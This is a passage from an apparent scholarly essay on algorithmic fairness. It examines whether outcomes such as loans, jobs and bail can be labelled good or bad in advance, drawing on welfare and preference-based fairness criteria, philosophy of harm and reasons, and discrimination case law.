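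More seriously, the welfare ratio doesn't detect a lender that shuts women out. Suppose a lender approves only men who will repay and rejects every woman. No one defaults, so its welfare ratio is also 1, although the ratio of approval rates is 0. The measure is still useful for comparing how well men and women avoid default. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the decision trees spread defaults more evenly between men and women.

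Raising τ by one point, to 0, makes a wrongful refusal count as a bad outcome. The measure then compares how accurate the lender's decisions are for each group. If 70% of the rejected women would have repaid, the lender in the second test decides correctly for 30% of women and for every man it approves. If it also made no mistakes about the men it refused, its ratio falls from a perfect 1 to 0.3, even though the decisions and applicants are the same.

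Another questionable judgment in the table is that a repaid loan and a justified refusal both have a welfare of 0. A loan can therefore hurt an applicant but never help one who would otherwise have received a justified refusal. That may be reasonable for the lender's accounts, but people apply for loans because they expect to benefit from them.

*W* and τ, rather than the label, therefore determine outcome polarity. The general criterion still improves on a fixed label because it can treat the same approval as good for one applicant and bad for another. It also requires an analyst to write the values down, so other people can object to them.

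### Separate values for lenders and borrowers

An obvious repair is to stop measuring the applicant's welfare by the lender's costs. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives the lender and the applicant separate utility functions, which assign a number to each result. For German credit, the lender's utility depends on interest and on losses from default. The applicant's utility is +10 for a loan they repay, −5 for a loan they default on, −1 for a refusal when they would have repaid, and 0 for a refusal when they would have defaulted. With these values, the lender that rejects every woman no longer looks fair, because the women's average utility is below zero while the men who receive loans get +10 each.

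A third utility function, the "social planner's", scores how fairly the policy treats the groups. Gupta and colleagues try two versions. The egalitarian version minimizes the gap between the groups' average utilities. The Rawlsian version maximizes the average utility of whichever group is worse off.

The two versions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one policy gives the groups averages of 3 and 5, and another gives both groups an average of 2. An egalitarian planner prefers the second policy because it has no gap. A Rawlsian planner prefers the first because the worse-off group gets 3 instead of 2. A policy can satisfy strict equality by making a better-off group worse off, which may help nobody.

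In the German credit example, a lender with separate rules for men and women could follow the Rawlsian version and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Eliminating the gap entirely left it with less than 75%. Both results used the same data and the same values for applicants, so how much utility the lender appeared to lose by being fair depended on which idea of justice the researchers chose. Gupta and colleagues recommend showing everyone involved the full range of achievable trade-offs before anyone picks a policy.

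They also consider lotteries, in which a lender could give each applicant a chance of approval that rises smoothly with their score, instead of approving everyone above a cut-off. Across five data sets on credit, hiring and hospital care, lotteries often allowed smaller gaps at the same utility for the decision-maker, but they made little difference under the Rawlsian version. Lotteries also raise the question of whether two applicants with identical scores should be able to get different answers.

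Gupta and colleagues do not claim that their values are the right ones. They argue that the general pattern of trade-offs depends on a few features, such as whether lender and borrower want the same results, rather than on the exact numbers. They found similar patterns after giving female applicants a larger benefit from repaid loans. This supports their argument about the general pattern, but it doesn't show whether a particular loan was good for a particular borrower.

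### Preferences instead of parity

Another approach is to drop the requirement of equal results and check whether anyone would rather have been treated differently. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) defines two such criteria for groups. Preferred treatment means each group does at least as well under its own decision rule as it would under another group's rule. Preferred impact means each group does at least as well as it would under a rule that enforces parity. For instance, if 40% of each group would get loans under parity, a rule that gives loans to 50% of one group and 60% of the other satisfies preferred impact despite the gap.

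These criteria relax parity but keep the favourable label. Zafar and colleagues measure a group's benefit by the share of its members who receive the "beneficial" outcome, so a higher share always counts as a greater benefit. In the lending example above, a rule that raised group A's rate from 40% to 70% would increase A's benefit by this measure, even though the average change in its members' scores would fall from +12 to −6. Zafar and colleagues also recognize that some members may not share their group's overall preference, but they leave individual preferences for later work.

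*Envy-freeness*, an idea from the economics of dividing goods, starts with individuals. A set of decisions is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's result. Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, apply it to automated decisions. Writing *h(x)* for what person *x* receives and *u* for utility, the condition is

u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for every other person x′.

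In one example, Bob gets a credit card with worse terms than Alice's, such as a higher annual fee. That isn't unfair if his card's rewards suit him better and he would not want to swap.

Envy-freeness works well when people want different things but badly when they all want the same thing. If every applicant wants a loan, it requires the lender to give everyone the same chance of one, however unlikely some of them are to repay. Balcan and her co-authors accept that this is unreasonable and say their approach suits decisions with a wider range of outcomes, such as which advertisement to show.

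Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, try to keep the advantages of envy-freeness without this consequence. They start from individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Let *d(i, j)* be how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and let *D* be how different two treatments are. Individual fairness requires the difference in treatment to be no larger than the difference between the people. The preference-informed version allows a larger difference if person *i* likes their own treatment at least as much as some alternative treatment *q* that would have satisfied the rule:

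D(q, treatment of j) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes their own treatment at least as much as q.

Two bank customers, Ana and Ben, are equally likely to repay what they borrow. The bank is deciding whether to let their accounts go below zero for a fee. Ana's income is irregular, and she values this overdraft at +4. Ben is trying to control his spending and would rather have the bank decline his card, so he values the overdraft at −2. Both value having no overdraft at 0.

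| Policy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both get an overdraft | +4 | −2 |
| Neither gets one | 0 | 0 |
| Each has a 50% chance | +2 | −1 |
| Only Ana gets one | +4 | 0 |

Individual fairness allows only the first three policies, because Ana and Ben are equally good risks. But no equal policy is better for either of them than the unequal one, and both prefer the unequal one to the lottery. The unequal policy is also envy-free, since neither would swap. It satisfies the preference-informed criterion because treating Ana the same as Ben would leave her with no overdraft, and she prefers what she has. Ben prefers having no overdraft to getting what Ana got.

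Another applicant, Cal, wants an overdraft but is very unlikely to repay it. If the bank refuses him, Cal envies Ana and the policy is no longer envy-free. The preference-informed criterion can still allow the refusal, because Cal and Ana differ in a way that matters for lending.

Kim and colleagues also sketch a version for groups. Suppose all 100 customers in one group want an overdraft, but only 50 of 100 in another group do. If the bank gives everyone what they want, the selection rates are 100% and 50%. Their ratio of 0.5 fails the four-fifths test even though every customer is satisfied. The preference-informed version of demographic parity allows this gap because it results from the customers' preferences.

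The main disagreement between these approaches is about what an analyst can realistically measure. The preference-informed criterion needs a measure, for each decision, of how similar any two people are. Balcan and colleagues think even a believable approximation of this measure is unrealistic, while researchers already have methods for estimating people's utilities. Kim and colleagues answer that measures such as credit risk scores already exist, and that without a similarity measure, envy-freeness treats ordinary disappointment as discrimination. For lending, Kim and colleagues have the better argument, because a lender can hardly ignore default risk. But a biased risk score would make two similar people look different and so excuse treating them unequally.

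### Asking people what benefits them

All of these criteria need information about what people value, and researchers have started to collect some. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), who build fairness criteria from people's own judgments, point out that existing criteria already rest on unstated assumptions about what people value. They divide the facts about a person into desert, which can justify a different result, and circumstance, which can't. In their framework, fairness requires people with equal desert to have the same distribution of benefit, whatever their circumstances. Equalized odds is a special case that measures desert by the actual outcome and benefit by the prediction.

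They asked people recruited online for those answers instead of assuming them. Each participant answered 55 questions about hypothetical defendants, whose details came from the COMPAS data. A typical question described two defendants and asked which deserved leniency more, or which would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. The researchers then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact. In their model, a participant chooses the defendant with the higher estimated benefit about 69% of the time when the gap is 0.5, and more often as the gap grows.

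When participants judged what a person deserved and how much the person benefited, they considered race, gender, age and criminal history as well as the prediction and whether the person reoffended. This is evidence against treating the predicted label as a person's whole benefit. But the participants were judging what would be good for strangers in an imaginary case. Yaghini and colleagues describe the study as small and do not recommend settling moral questions by crowdsourcing.

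In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise, all potential subjects of credit ratings, to choose which characteristics to protect, which fairness metrics to use and how large a gap to accept. The participants considered many characteristics that the law does not protect, chose different metrics for different characteristics and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own criteria.

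These results suggest that ordinary people can make detailed choices about fairness, but the results are only indirect evidence about welfare. Luo and colleagues asked participants what would be fair, not whether getting credit would be good for them. A person could want a bank to approve men and women at equal rates and still know that a loan would ruin her. The surveys in which people under sentence said how much probation they would accept to avoid prison come closer to measuring welfare, because the respondents were judging their own trade-offs.

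### Who chooses the values

The most common objection is that whoever sets *W* can decide the result. The lending studies already disagree about when a loan is good for the applicant. Each study's values imply a chance of repayment above which a loan is better than a refusal:

| Values | A loan beats a refusal when the chance of repayment is above | Applicant with a 50% chance | Applicant with a 75% chance |
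|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 31% | Better off with the loan | Better off with the loan |
| Liu and colleagues | 67% | Worse off | Better off |
| Blandin and Kash | 83% | Worse off | Worse off |

Liu and colleagues based their numbers on changes in credit scores, Blandin and Kash based theirs on a lender's costs, and Gupta and colleagues took theirs from earlier research. None of them obtained the numbers by asking borrowers. A bank that wanted to justify a lending policy could choose whichever set made the policy look best.

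One reply is that a favourable label also assigns values to outcomes, but does so implicitly. Coding every approval as 1 and every refusal as 0 implies that a loan is equally good for someone certain to repay and someone certain to default. None of the three studies accepts that implication, and borrowers probably wouldn't either.

A stronger reply is that people can disagree about the values and still agree about which group did worse. Return to the bank that lends to 60 of 100 people in group G, of whom 30 default, and to 40 of 100 in group H, of whom 2 default. Let a repaid loan be worth 1, a default −k and a refusal −r. The totals are

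G: 30 − 30k − 40r
H: 38 − 2k − 60r

and H's lead is 8 + 28k − 20r. If refusals have no effect, H is ahead however harmful a default is, and even if it does no harm at all. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan gains, so that k = 1, the result changes only when a refusal costs more than 1.8, nearly twice as much as a default.

H is also ahead under the values from all three studies, whatever the refused applicants would have done with a loan. An analyst who reports the range of values that support a conclusion gives critics something specific to dispute. If the result changes within a plausible range of values, the data don't identify a disadvantaged group.

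### Preferences shaped by poor options

People often stop wanting what they don't expect to get. Someone whom banks have refused several times may say that she would rather not borrow, and a criterion based on her preference would then count her exclusion as fair. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. They are a serious problem for preference-based criteria because discrimination can produce them.

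Kim and colleagues describe a platform that advertises a well-paid technology job and children's toys. Some qualified parents are more interested in the toys, and the preference-informed criterion lets the platform show them the job advertisement less often. That seems harmless if the parents already have jobs they like, but more worrying if the platform estimates interest from past clicks and has rarely shown mothers such jobs. Balcan and her co-authors call click-through rates an excellent stand-in for utility in advertising, but people also click on advertisements for high-cost loans that they later regret.

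Ignoring stated preferences also has drawbacks. A bank that gave Ben an overdraft because his preference might be adaptive would be overruling him about his own money. A more careful policy is to test whether a preference changes when people have better options. The platform could show the job advertisement to a random sample of parents for a few months and see whether their interest rises. If it does, their earlier lack of interest was a poor reason to show them fewer jobs. If it doesn't, the case for respecting the preference is stronger, though the test can't undo influences from outside the platform. Surveys also can't settle whether satisfying a preference is what makes something good for a person.

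### Strategic answers

People may also misstate their preferences when their answers affect what they get. Suppose a lender has 100 cheap loans and asks applicants to rate from 1 to 10 how much they would benefit. Anyone who wants a loan has a reason to answer 10, and applicants who answer honestly lose out to those who exaggerate.

People have less reason to misstate what they want when there is enough for everyone. In the overdraft example, Ana and Ben each do best by telling the truth, because each gets what they ask for and neither person's answer affects the other's outcome. An auditor can also survey people anonymously after the decision, asking whether they wanted the outcome they received. Their answers then can't win them a loan, although some people may still exaggerate to punish a bank they dislike.

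An employer that sends women to lower-paid jobs has an incentive to claim that women prefer those jobs. None of the preference-based criteria prevents this if the employer also supplies the evidence about preferences. A regulator could require an independent survey, or ask whether the employer offered men and women the same choice of jobs on the same terms. Equal offers are easier to verify than preferences, though people can feel free to decline an offer only if declining would do them little harm.

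### Missing data

The data sets researchers commonly use don't record what people wanted. Kim and colleagues assume the decision-maker already knows everyone's preferences. They note that learning these preferences would require some trial and error, which could itself be unfair to people while it lasted.

An audit needs less information than a decision about each person. An auditor needs answers from roughly 400 randomly chosen members of a group to estimate, within about five percentage points, what share wanted the outcome they received. The estimate will be wrong if the people who don't answer differ from those who do, as borrowers in default may well.

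Using preferences to make decisions is harder, because a rule that is envy-free for the people in a survey may not be envy-free for the next applicant. Balcan and colleagues prove that if a lender can use any rule, the survey may have to grow exponentially with the number of characteristics that describe each person. If the lender combines a few simple rules, a much smaller survey is enough.

Surveys can't reveal whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Sometimes an analyst doesn't need to know this, as in the comparison of G and H. Otherwise the lender has to find out by approving some people it would normally refuse. The lotteries that Gupta and colleagues propose would do this for applicants near the cut-off, where the lender is least certain. Some of those borrowers would default, so a lender that ran such a lottery to learn about welfare should limit the size of the loans and tell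 applicants about the risk.

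## Whether an outcome can have a fixed moral polarity

An analyst who knew what every applicant wanted, and how each would have fared with and without a loan, would still need an account of what makes a loan good for a person, and philosophers disagree about this. They also disagree about whether any feature of a decision always counts in the same direction, which analysts must assume when they label an outcome good or bad in advance.

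### Good, good for someone, and owed

Philosophers usually divide normative concepts into evaluative ones, such as good, bad and indifferent, and deontic ones, such as obligatory, permissible and forbidden. Tappolet gives several ways to tell them apart in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*. Value comes in degrees, so one loan can be better than another, but an action can't be slightly obligatory. Almost anything can be good or bad, including people, objects and states of affairs, while deontic concepts apply mainly to what people can choose to do.

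By these tests, the polarity that Watkins and colleagues call deontic is mostly evaluative. In hiring, the polarity is the presumption that employment is good for people. This is a claim about value, because being hired is something that happens to an applicant, and one job can be better for her than another.

Calling an outcome good or bad is also a claim about its value for a particular person. Some things may be good without qualification, as people often say of knowledge, but many are good for one person and bad for another. Refusing a risky loan may be good for the bank, good for an applicant who would have defaulted, and bad for the shop where she would have spent the money. A criterion that compares how groups are doing must be based on what is good for the decision subject. Even if being hired is good for her, being rejected isn't necessarily bad for her, because it may leave her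 exactly where she was.

A deontic claim would add that somebody owes the person the outcome. A stranger's gift of $100 is good for the recipient, but the stranger didn't owe it. A court owes a prisoner his release on the day his sentence ends, even if release is bad for him because it is January and he has nowhere to sleep.

A deontic label can be more stable than an evaluative one. Suppose a county must send a postal ballot to every registered voter, and ballots reach 98% of one group and 90% of another. An analyst can tell that the second group has a complaint without asking who wanted to vote, because the county owes every registered voter a ballot. Employers don't owe every applicant a job, so in hiring an analyst would first have to identify the people with a claim to one. Equal opportunity comes close to doing this when *Y* = 1 picks out people who have earned the decision.

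Tappolet also points out that goods do not combine the way obligations do. Someone who ought to keep a promise to Pierre and a promise to Paul ought to keep both. But even if marrying either Pierre or Paul would be good, marrying both might be a nightmare. The same can be true of loans. Either of two lenders could help a family by lending it $5,000 to repair a roof, but if both do, the repayments may bankrupt the family, even though each lender's data would show a favourable outcome.

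### Better or worse than what

The leading theory of what makes an event good or bad for someone is the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it formally: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen. The closest possible world is, roughly, how things would otherwise have gone. If *W*₁ is how well a person's life goes with the event and *W*₀ is how well it would have gone without it, the event's value for that person is

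W₁ − W₀.

A positive result is a benefit and a negative one is a harm.

Suppose a judge releases defendants before trial with electronic ankle monitors. Suppose also that unconditional release is worth 10 to a defendant, release with a monitor 6, and jail 0. The monitor is then a benefit of 6 to someone the judge would otherwise have jailed, but a harm of 4 to someone the judge would otherwise have released unconditionally. The data would record the same outcome for both.

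If the judge is biased, the group treated more harshly can appear to gain from monitoring because its alternative was worse. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups get monitors. In one group, the judge would otherwise have jailed 20 and freed 80, so the average effect is (20 × 6 − 80 × 4) / 100, or −2. In the other, the judge would otherwise have jailed 80 and freed 20, so the average is +4. An auditor checking for bias would do better to compare monitoring with unconditional release for everyone, which gives −4 for both groups, and to count the jailings separately.

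The value of a bad job also depends on what it is compared with. The farm worker took a dangerous job, worth −4 to him, because the alternative was eviction, worth −10. Suppose his life was worth 2 before his old farm closed, and a safe version of the new job would be worth 1.

| Compared with | Value of the comparison | Effect of the dangerous job |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction without a job | −10 | +6 |
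| His life before the farm closed | 2 | −6 |
| The same job with proper safety equipment | 1 | −5 |

The counterfactual account uses the first row. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a rival account, on which an event harms someone by causing them to be worse off relative to a historical baseline, as in the second row. This baseline captures the worker's sense of loss, but that loss seems due more to the farm's closure than to the employer who hired him. If the employer owes workers safe conditions, the third row introduces a deontic claim. The employer can then have both wronged and benefited the worker, which may be the most natural description of exploitation. A single label for "hired" can't express both the wrong and the benefit.

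*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) responds to the objection that the account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting them. The word "overall" in Hanna's definition helps answer this objection, because a job can injure a worker's back, which is a harm, and still leave him better off overall.

Cases of preemption, in which one cause acts before another can, are harder. Suppose biased software rejects a woman's application, and an equally biased manager would have rejected her otherwise. She would not have got the job either way, so the software's rejection has a value of zero and doesn't count as a harm. The manager never saw her application, so he didn't harm her either. On this account, no event harmed her, even though she seems to have a complaint.

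In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme traces such problems to the account's use of one criterion for every act. Thieme would focus instead on the alternatives relevant to the question that a situation raises. An auditor of the software could then compare being rejected with being hired and ignore what the manager would have done. This gives the intuitive answer, but the auditor has to choose the question first.

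Omissions cause a similar problem that matters less for fairness. A woman would be better off if a passing stranger gave her a car, but the stranger doesn't harm her by walking on. Rejecting an applicant may likewise withhold a benefit without doing any harm. Whether rejection is a harm or a withheld benefit makes little difference when comparing groups. Suppose an employer hires 30% of one group and 20% of another. If being hired is worth 3 and being rejected 0, the group averages are 0.9 and 0.6. If being hired is worth 0 and being rejected −3, they are −2.1 and −2.4. The difference is 0.3 in both cases.

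Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as the best physical theories suggest, the usual version of the counterfactual account makes every event's value indeterminate, from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. If a released defendant had been jailed instead, he might have caught a fatal infection, or met a cellmate who later gave him a job. Analysts avoid this problem by averaging over what was likely to happen, as in the lending studies. The average describes a person's prospects, but it may be wrong about how the decision affected him.

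The account also depends on what well-being is. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the account's neutrality on this question, which its supporters count as an advantage, is illusory. For the people under sentence who told researchers they would choose prison over probation, prison is better if well-being consists in getting what one wants. If well-being includes liberty and family life whether or not a person wants them, probation may be better. The polarity of probation can reverse with the theory of well-being, even if the facts about the sentence and the person stay the same.

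On the counterfactual account, a criterion can label an outcome as good in advance only if everyone faces the same alternative and the outcome is better than that alternative for each person. Unconditional release instead of jail before trial comes close to meeting this condition. Being hired or granted a loan does not, because the terms and the alternatives differ too much between people.

### Features that switch direction

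Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is a more radical challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines it as the doctrine that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. The fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. A law against an action is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes with private life, it can be a reason to do it in protest.

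Being hired is usually good for someone, but in some cases it is a harm rather than a benefit that something else outweighs. A job with a long commute may be bad for someone on balance, even though being hired still counts as a benefit. When a trafficker hires someone, being hired is what puts the person in danger. An analyst could handle the first case by subtracting the burden of the commute, but would have to count being hired as a harm when the recruiter is a trafficker.

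Under holism, both pain and the color of a shoelace can count for or against an action, so it is puzzling that pain seems so much more closely tied to badness. Dancy answers that some features have a default. In a passage quoted in *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge, 2007), he writes that some reasons "arrive switched on", although circumstances can switch them off. Pain counts against an action without further explanation. If it counts in favor, as when it is part of an athletic achievement, something has to explain why. Dancy applies the same idea to value, so one could say that being hired is good by default and that fraud changes that.

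McKeever and Ridge argue that this distinction fails if it is meant to describe the nature of the features. They see no real difference between saying that pleasure is a reason unless sadism defeats it and saying that pleasure is a reason only when it isn't sadistic. By the same argument, "being hired is good unless the job is fraudulent" is equivalent to "being hired is good only if the job is honest". McKeever and Ridge do accept a pragmatic version, in which a default is a useful assumption in a particular setting.

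The pragmatic version suits fairness software because the two wordings lead to different behavior when information is missing. If a job counts as good "unless" there is fraud, an analyst who knows nothing about fraud counts it as good, whereas "only if" there is no fraud requires the analyst to check first. Counting the job as good by default is sensible for a large retailer's hiring data but reckless for an agency that recruits migrant workers and holds their passports.

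Generalists, who reject Dancy's view, reply that a feature always counts in the same direction once it is fully described. They say a promise extracted by force may give no reason to act, but a free promise to do something that isn't immoral always does. Dancy answers that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be one, since the promise is the reason to act and the absence of force only enables it.

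Some algebra shows how much of this dispute matters to an analyst. Let *H* = 1 if an employer hires someone and *F* = 1 if the job is fraudulent. Suppose an honest job is worth +3 to the person, a fraudulent one −5, and no job 0. A holist might write the value as

3H − 8HF,

where the second term is the switch. A generalist might prefer

3H(1 − F) − 5HF,

with one feature, being honestly hired, that is always good and another, being fraudulently hired, that is always bad. The two expressions are equal for every applicant. If the data include *F*, the analyst gets the same answer from either philosophy.

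The philosophies diverge if the list of conditions is endless. Dancy holds that unlimited properties can matter on occasion, so no set of columns could guarantee that a label is right for everybody. Comparing group averages doesn't require this guarantee, because a condition that affects one applicant in a million barely changes an average. The conditions that can distort the results of a fairness test are common ones that affect groups unequally, such as being unable to pay bail.

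Other generalists concede that many features count in favor of a decision in some cases and against it in others, but insist that some always count the same way. On this view, being hired counts in favor of a decision when it makes someone better off, and making someone better off always counts in favor. The welfare-based criteria have this structure. Dancy would look for exceptions even to this. He argues that wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. This is a good objection to the claim that every benefit gives someone a reason to provide it. It is a weaker objection to a criterion that only measures how people are doing, because the torturer is still more comfortable.

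Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* takes a middle position, that some considerations count for an action in some cases and against it in others, while other considerations always count the same way. Holism is also compatible with principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of Kant, who arguably thought that promoting a person's happiness counts in an action's favor only if the action is consistent with the moral law. The relevance of happiness then varies, but a principle explains the variation. A fairness criterion could similarly state when an outcome counts as good instead of fixing one label for all cases.

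The same entry describes Ravi Thakral's proposal that moral principles resemble generic statements. "Mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" are both true generics, but the second has far more exceptions, since most mosquitoes don't carry the virus. "Being granted bail is good for defendants" could be true in the same way even if many defendants gain nothing from it. A selection rate counts every grant equally, so an analyst needs to know how many defendants are exceptions and which groups they belong to.

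### Things that everyone wants

An analyst might try to avoid these problems by counting resources instead of results. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed comparing people by their shares of primary goods, which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He presumed that any rational person would want these whatever else they wanted. A devout farmer and an ambitious banker disagree about how to live, but both can use money and freedom. If Rawls was right, these goods have a fixed polarity, and an analyst can compare people's shares of them without measuring happiness.

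Amartya Sen argued in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. If two people each have $2,000 a month, but one uses a wheelchair and spends $700 on transport and care, that person has $1,300 left for everything else. Sen proposed comparing capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. Rawls later answered that his theory began with people whose capacities fell within a normal range and left other cases for a later stage. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but an auditor has to assess a data set that already includes disabled applicants.

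Sen's objection weakens the case for equal value more than the case for fixed polarity. The person who uses a wheelchair gets less from her $2,000, but another $100 would still help her. Money can occasionally do harm, as when a one-off payment puts someone over the asset limit for a benefit worth more than the payment, but it is good for its recipient far more reliably than most outcomes in fairness data. Loans and jobs are less reliably good because they combine primary goods with burdens. A loan provides money but creates a debt, and a job provides income but takes time and may be dangerous. An auditor who counts income and debt separately can label each as good or bad more consistently than the combined outcome "approved".

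The idea of capability also explains what is wrong with counting grants of bail. A grant gives every defendant who receives it the same legal permission to leave jail, but only those who can pay have the capability to leave. Sen's contrast between fasting and starving shows why ability matters as well as results. Both people go without food, but the one who is fasting could eat. A capability criterion would similarly distinguish someone who freely declines a job from someone who was never offered one.

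Even a real option isn't always welcome. Ben, the bank customer trying to control his spending, would rather not have an overdraft available. An employee might prefer a contract that rules out night shifts to one that lets her refuse them, because a manager could pressure her to agree. Such cases are probably less common than bad jobs and unaffordable loans, so it is safer to assume that having a real option is good than that using it is, although options are harder to observe than their use.

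### How courts decide whether treatment is worse

Courts face a version of this problem when an employer treats someone differently but denies that the treatment was worse. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) concerned Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant with a plainclothes job in an intelligence unit, regular weekday hours and a take-home car. Her new commander wanted to replace her with a man, and the department moved her to a uniformed job supervising patrol officers. She kept her rank and pay but lost the car and often had to work weekends.

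The lower courts rejected her claim under Title VII because the disadvantage wasn't significant. The Supreme Court held that she had to show only "some harm" to the terms or conditions of her employment. The transfer had to leave her worse off, but it didn't matter by how much. Under this standard, a judge must still decide whether one job is worse than another.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but would have dropped that requirement. "The discrimination is harm," he wrote, so a court only needs to find that the employer changed the job because of sex. In effect, he replaced an evaluative question with a deontic one, since an employer has a duty to its staff to make decisions without regard to sex, whichever job they would prefer. This solution doesn't work for a statistical criterion, because a gap in selection rates doesn't show that anyone acted because of group membership.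 The analyst still has to work out who fared worse.

Justice Samuel Alito complained that he had "no idea" what the majority's standard meant. He noted that people do not usually say they were harmed when a supermarket runs out of their favorite peanut butter. Sperino (2025), in *When Is Discrimination Harmful?*, points out that the ruling doesn't settle whether harm is objective or also depends on the employee's own view. At oral argument, the justices and lawyers discussed whether an employer could give women pink pens and men blue ones, and Sperino thinks the decision doesn't definitively answer that question. A sergeant who was tired of investigations might have welcomed Muldrow's transfer, but a personnel database would record the same event for both women.

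Later cases have extended the standard to events that could look neutral or even pleasant. Appeals courts have applied it to the rejection of a vacation request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Circuit Courts Develop Broader Standard for Workplace Bias Harm*. The Sixth Circuit has ruled that paid leave can count as harm, as Baker Donelson's *Think Paid Leave Eliminates Liability?* explains. Even on full pay, an employee on forced leave may lose her duties, her contact with colleagues and her reputation. However, *Muldrow's Some Harm Ambiguity* (2026) concludes that lower courts have varied in how they apply *Muldrow*.

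British law has a more developed test for detriment. In *Ministry of Defence v Jeremiah* (1979), men who volunteered for overtime at a weapons factory sometimes had to work in a very dirty workshop, and women did not. The men received a little extra pay for it, but the Court of Appeal still found a detriment. The House of Lords restated the test in *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003). Treatment is a detriment if a reasonable worker would or might think that, in all the circumstances, it was to their disadvantage. The worker doesn't need to have lost money, but an unjustified sense of grievance isn't enough.

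Reasonable workers can disagree under this test, because it requires only that one of them "might" see a disadvantage. One employee could suffer a detriment by being moved to night shifts and another by being kept off them. A tribunal can accept both claims because it hears each employee's circumstances before deciding whether the outcome was bad for them. Anyone using a criterion with a fixed label has to classify the outcome as good or bad before seeing such evidence.

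Rules meant to protect women show how a supposed benefit can turn out to burden a whole group. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, said that "romantic paternalism" had put women "not on a pedestal, but in a cage". He was describing the older attitude behind many sex-based laws, and he quoted an 1873 opinion that women's "natural and proper timidity" made them unfit for many occupations. The case itself concerned benefits that nobody doubted were good, rather than a protective rule. The Air Force gave married men housing and medical benefits for their wives automatically, but required Lieutenant Sharron Frontiero to prove that her husband depended on her for over half his support.

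Actual protective rules fit his description better. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld an Oregon law that limited women in factories and laundries to ten hours a day. The limit may have benefited a laundry worker whose employer would otherwise have demanded fourteen hours. But a similar limit gave employers a reason to hire a man over a woman who wanted a better-paid job with overtime. On the counterfactual account, the rule could help the first woman and harm the second. A holist could add that "protected from long hours" changed polarity as women's other opportunities improved. The judges of 1908 may also have been wrong about what most women would have chosen.

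In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer had barred women from jobs involving exposure to lead unless they had medical proof that they couldn't have children. Because lead can injure a fetus, an auditor would have had a medical reason to code "kept away from lead" as the favourable outcome, and would then have found that women were treated better than men. An auditor who coded "eligible for the job" as favourable would have found that men were treated better. The Supreme Court ruled that the policy was illegal sex discrimination, and that parents, not employers, should make decisions about the welfare of future children. The Court did not have to decide whether avoiding lead was better for these women than earning the wages, because the law entitled them to make that choice themselves.
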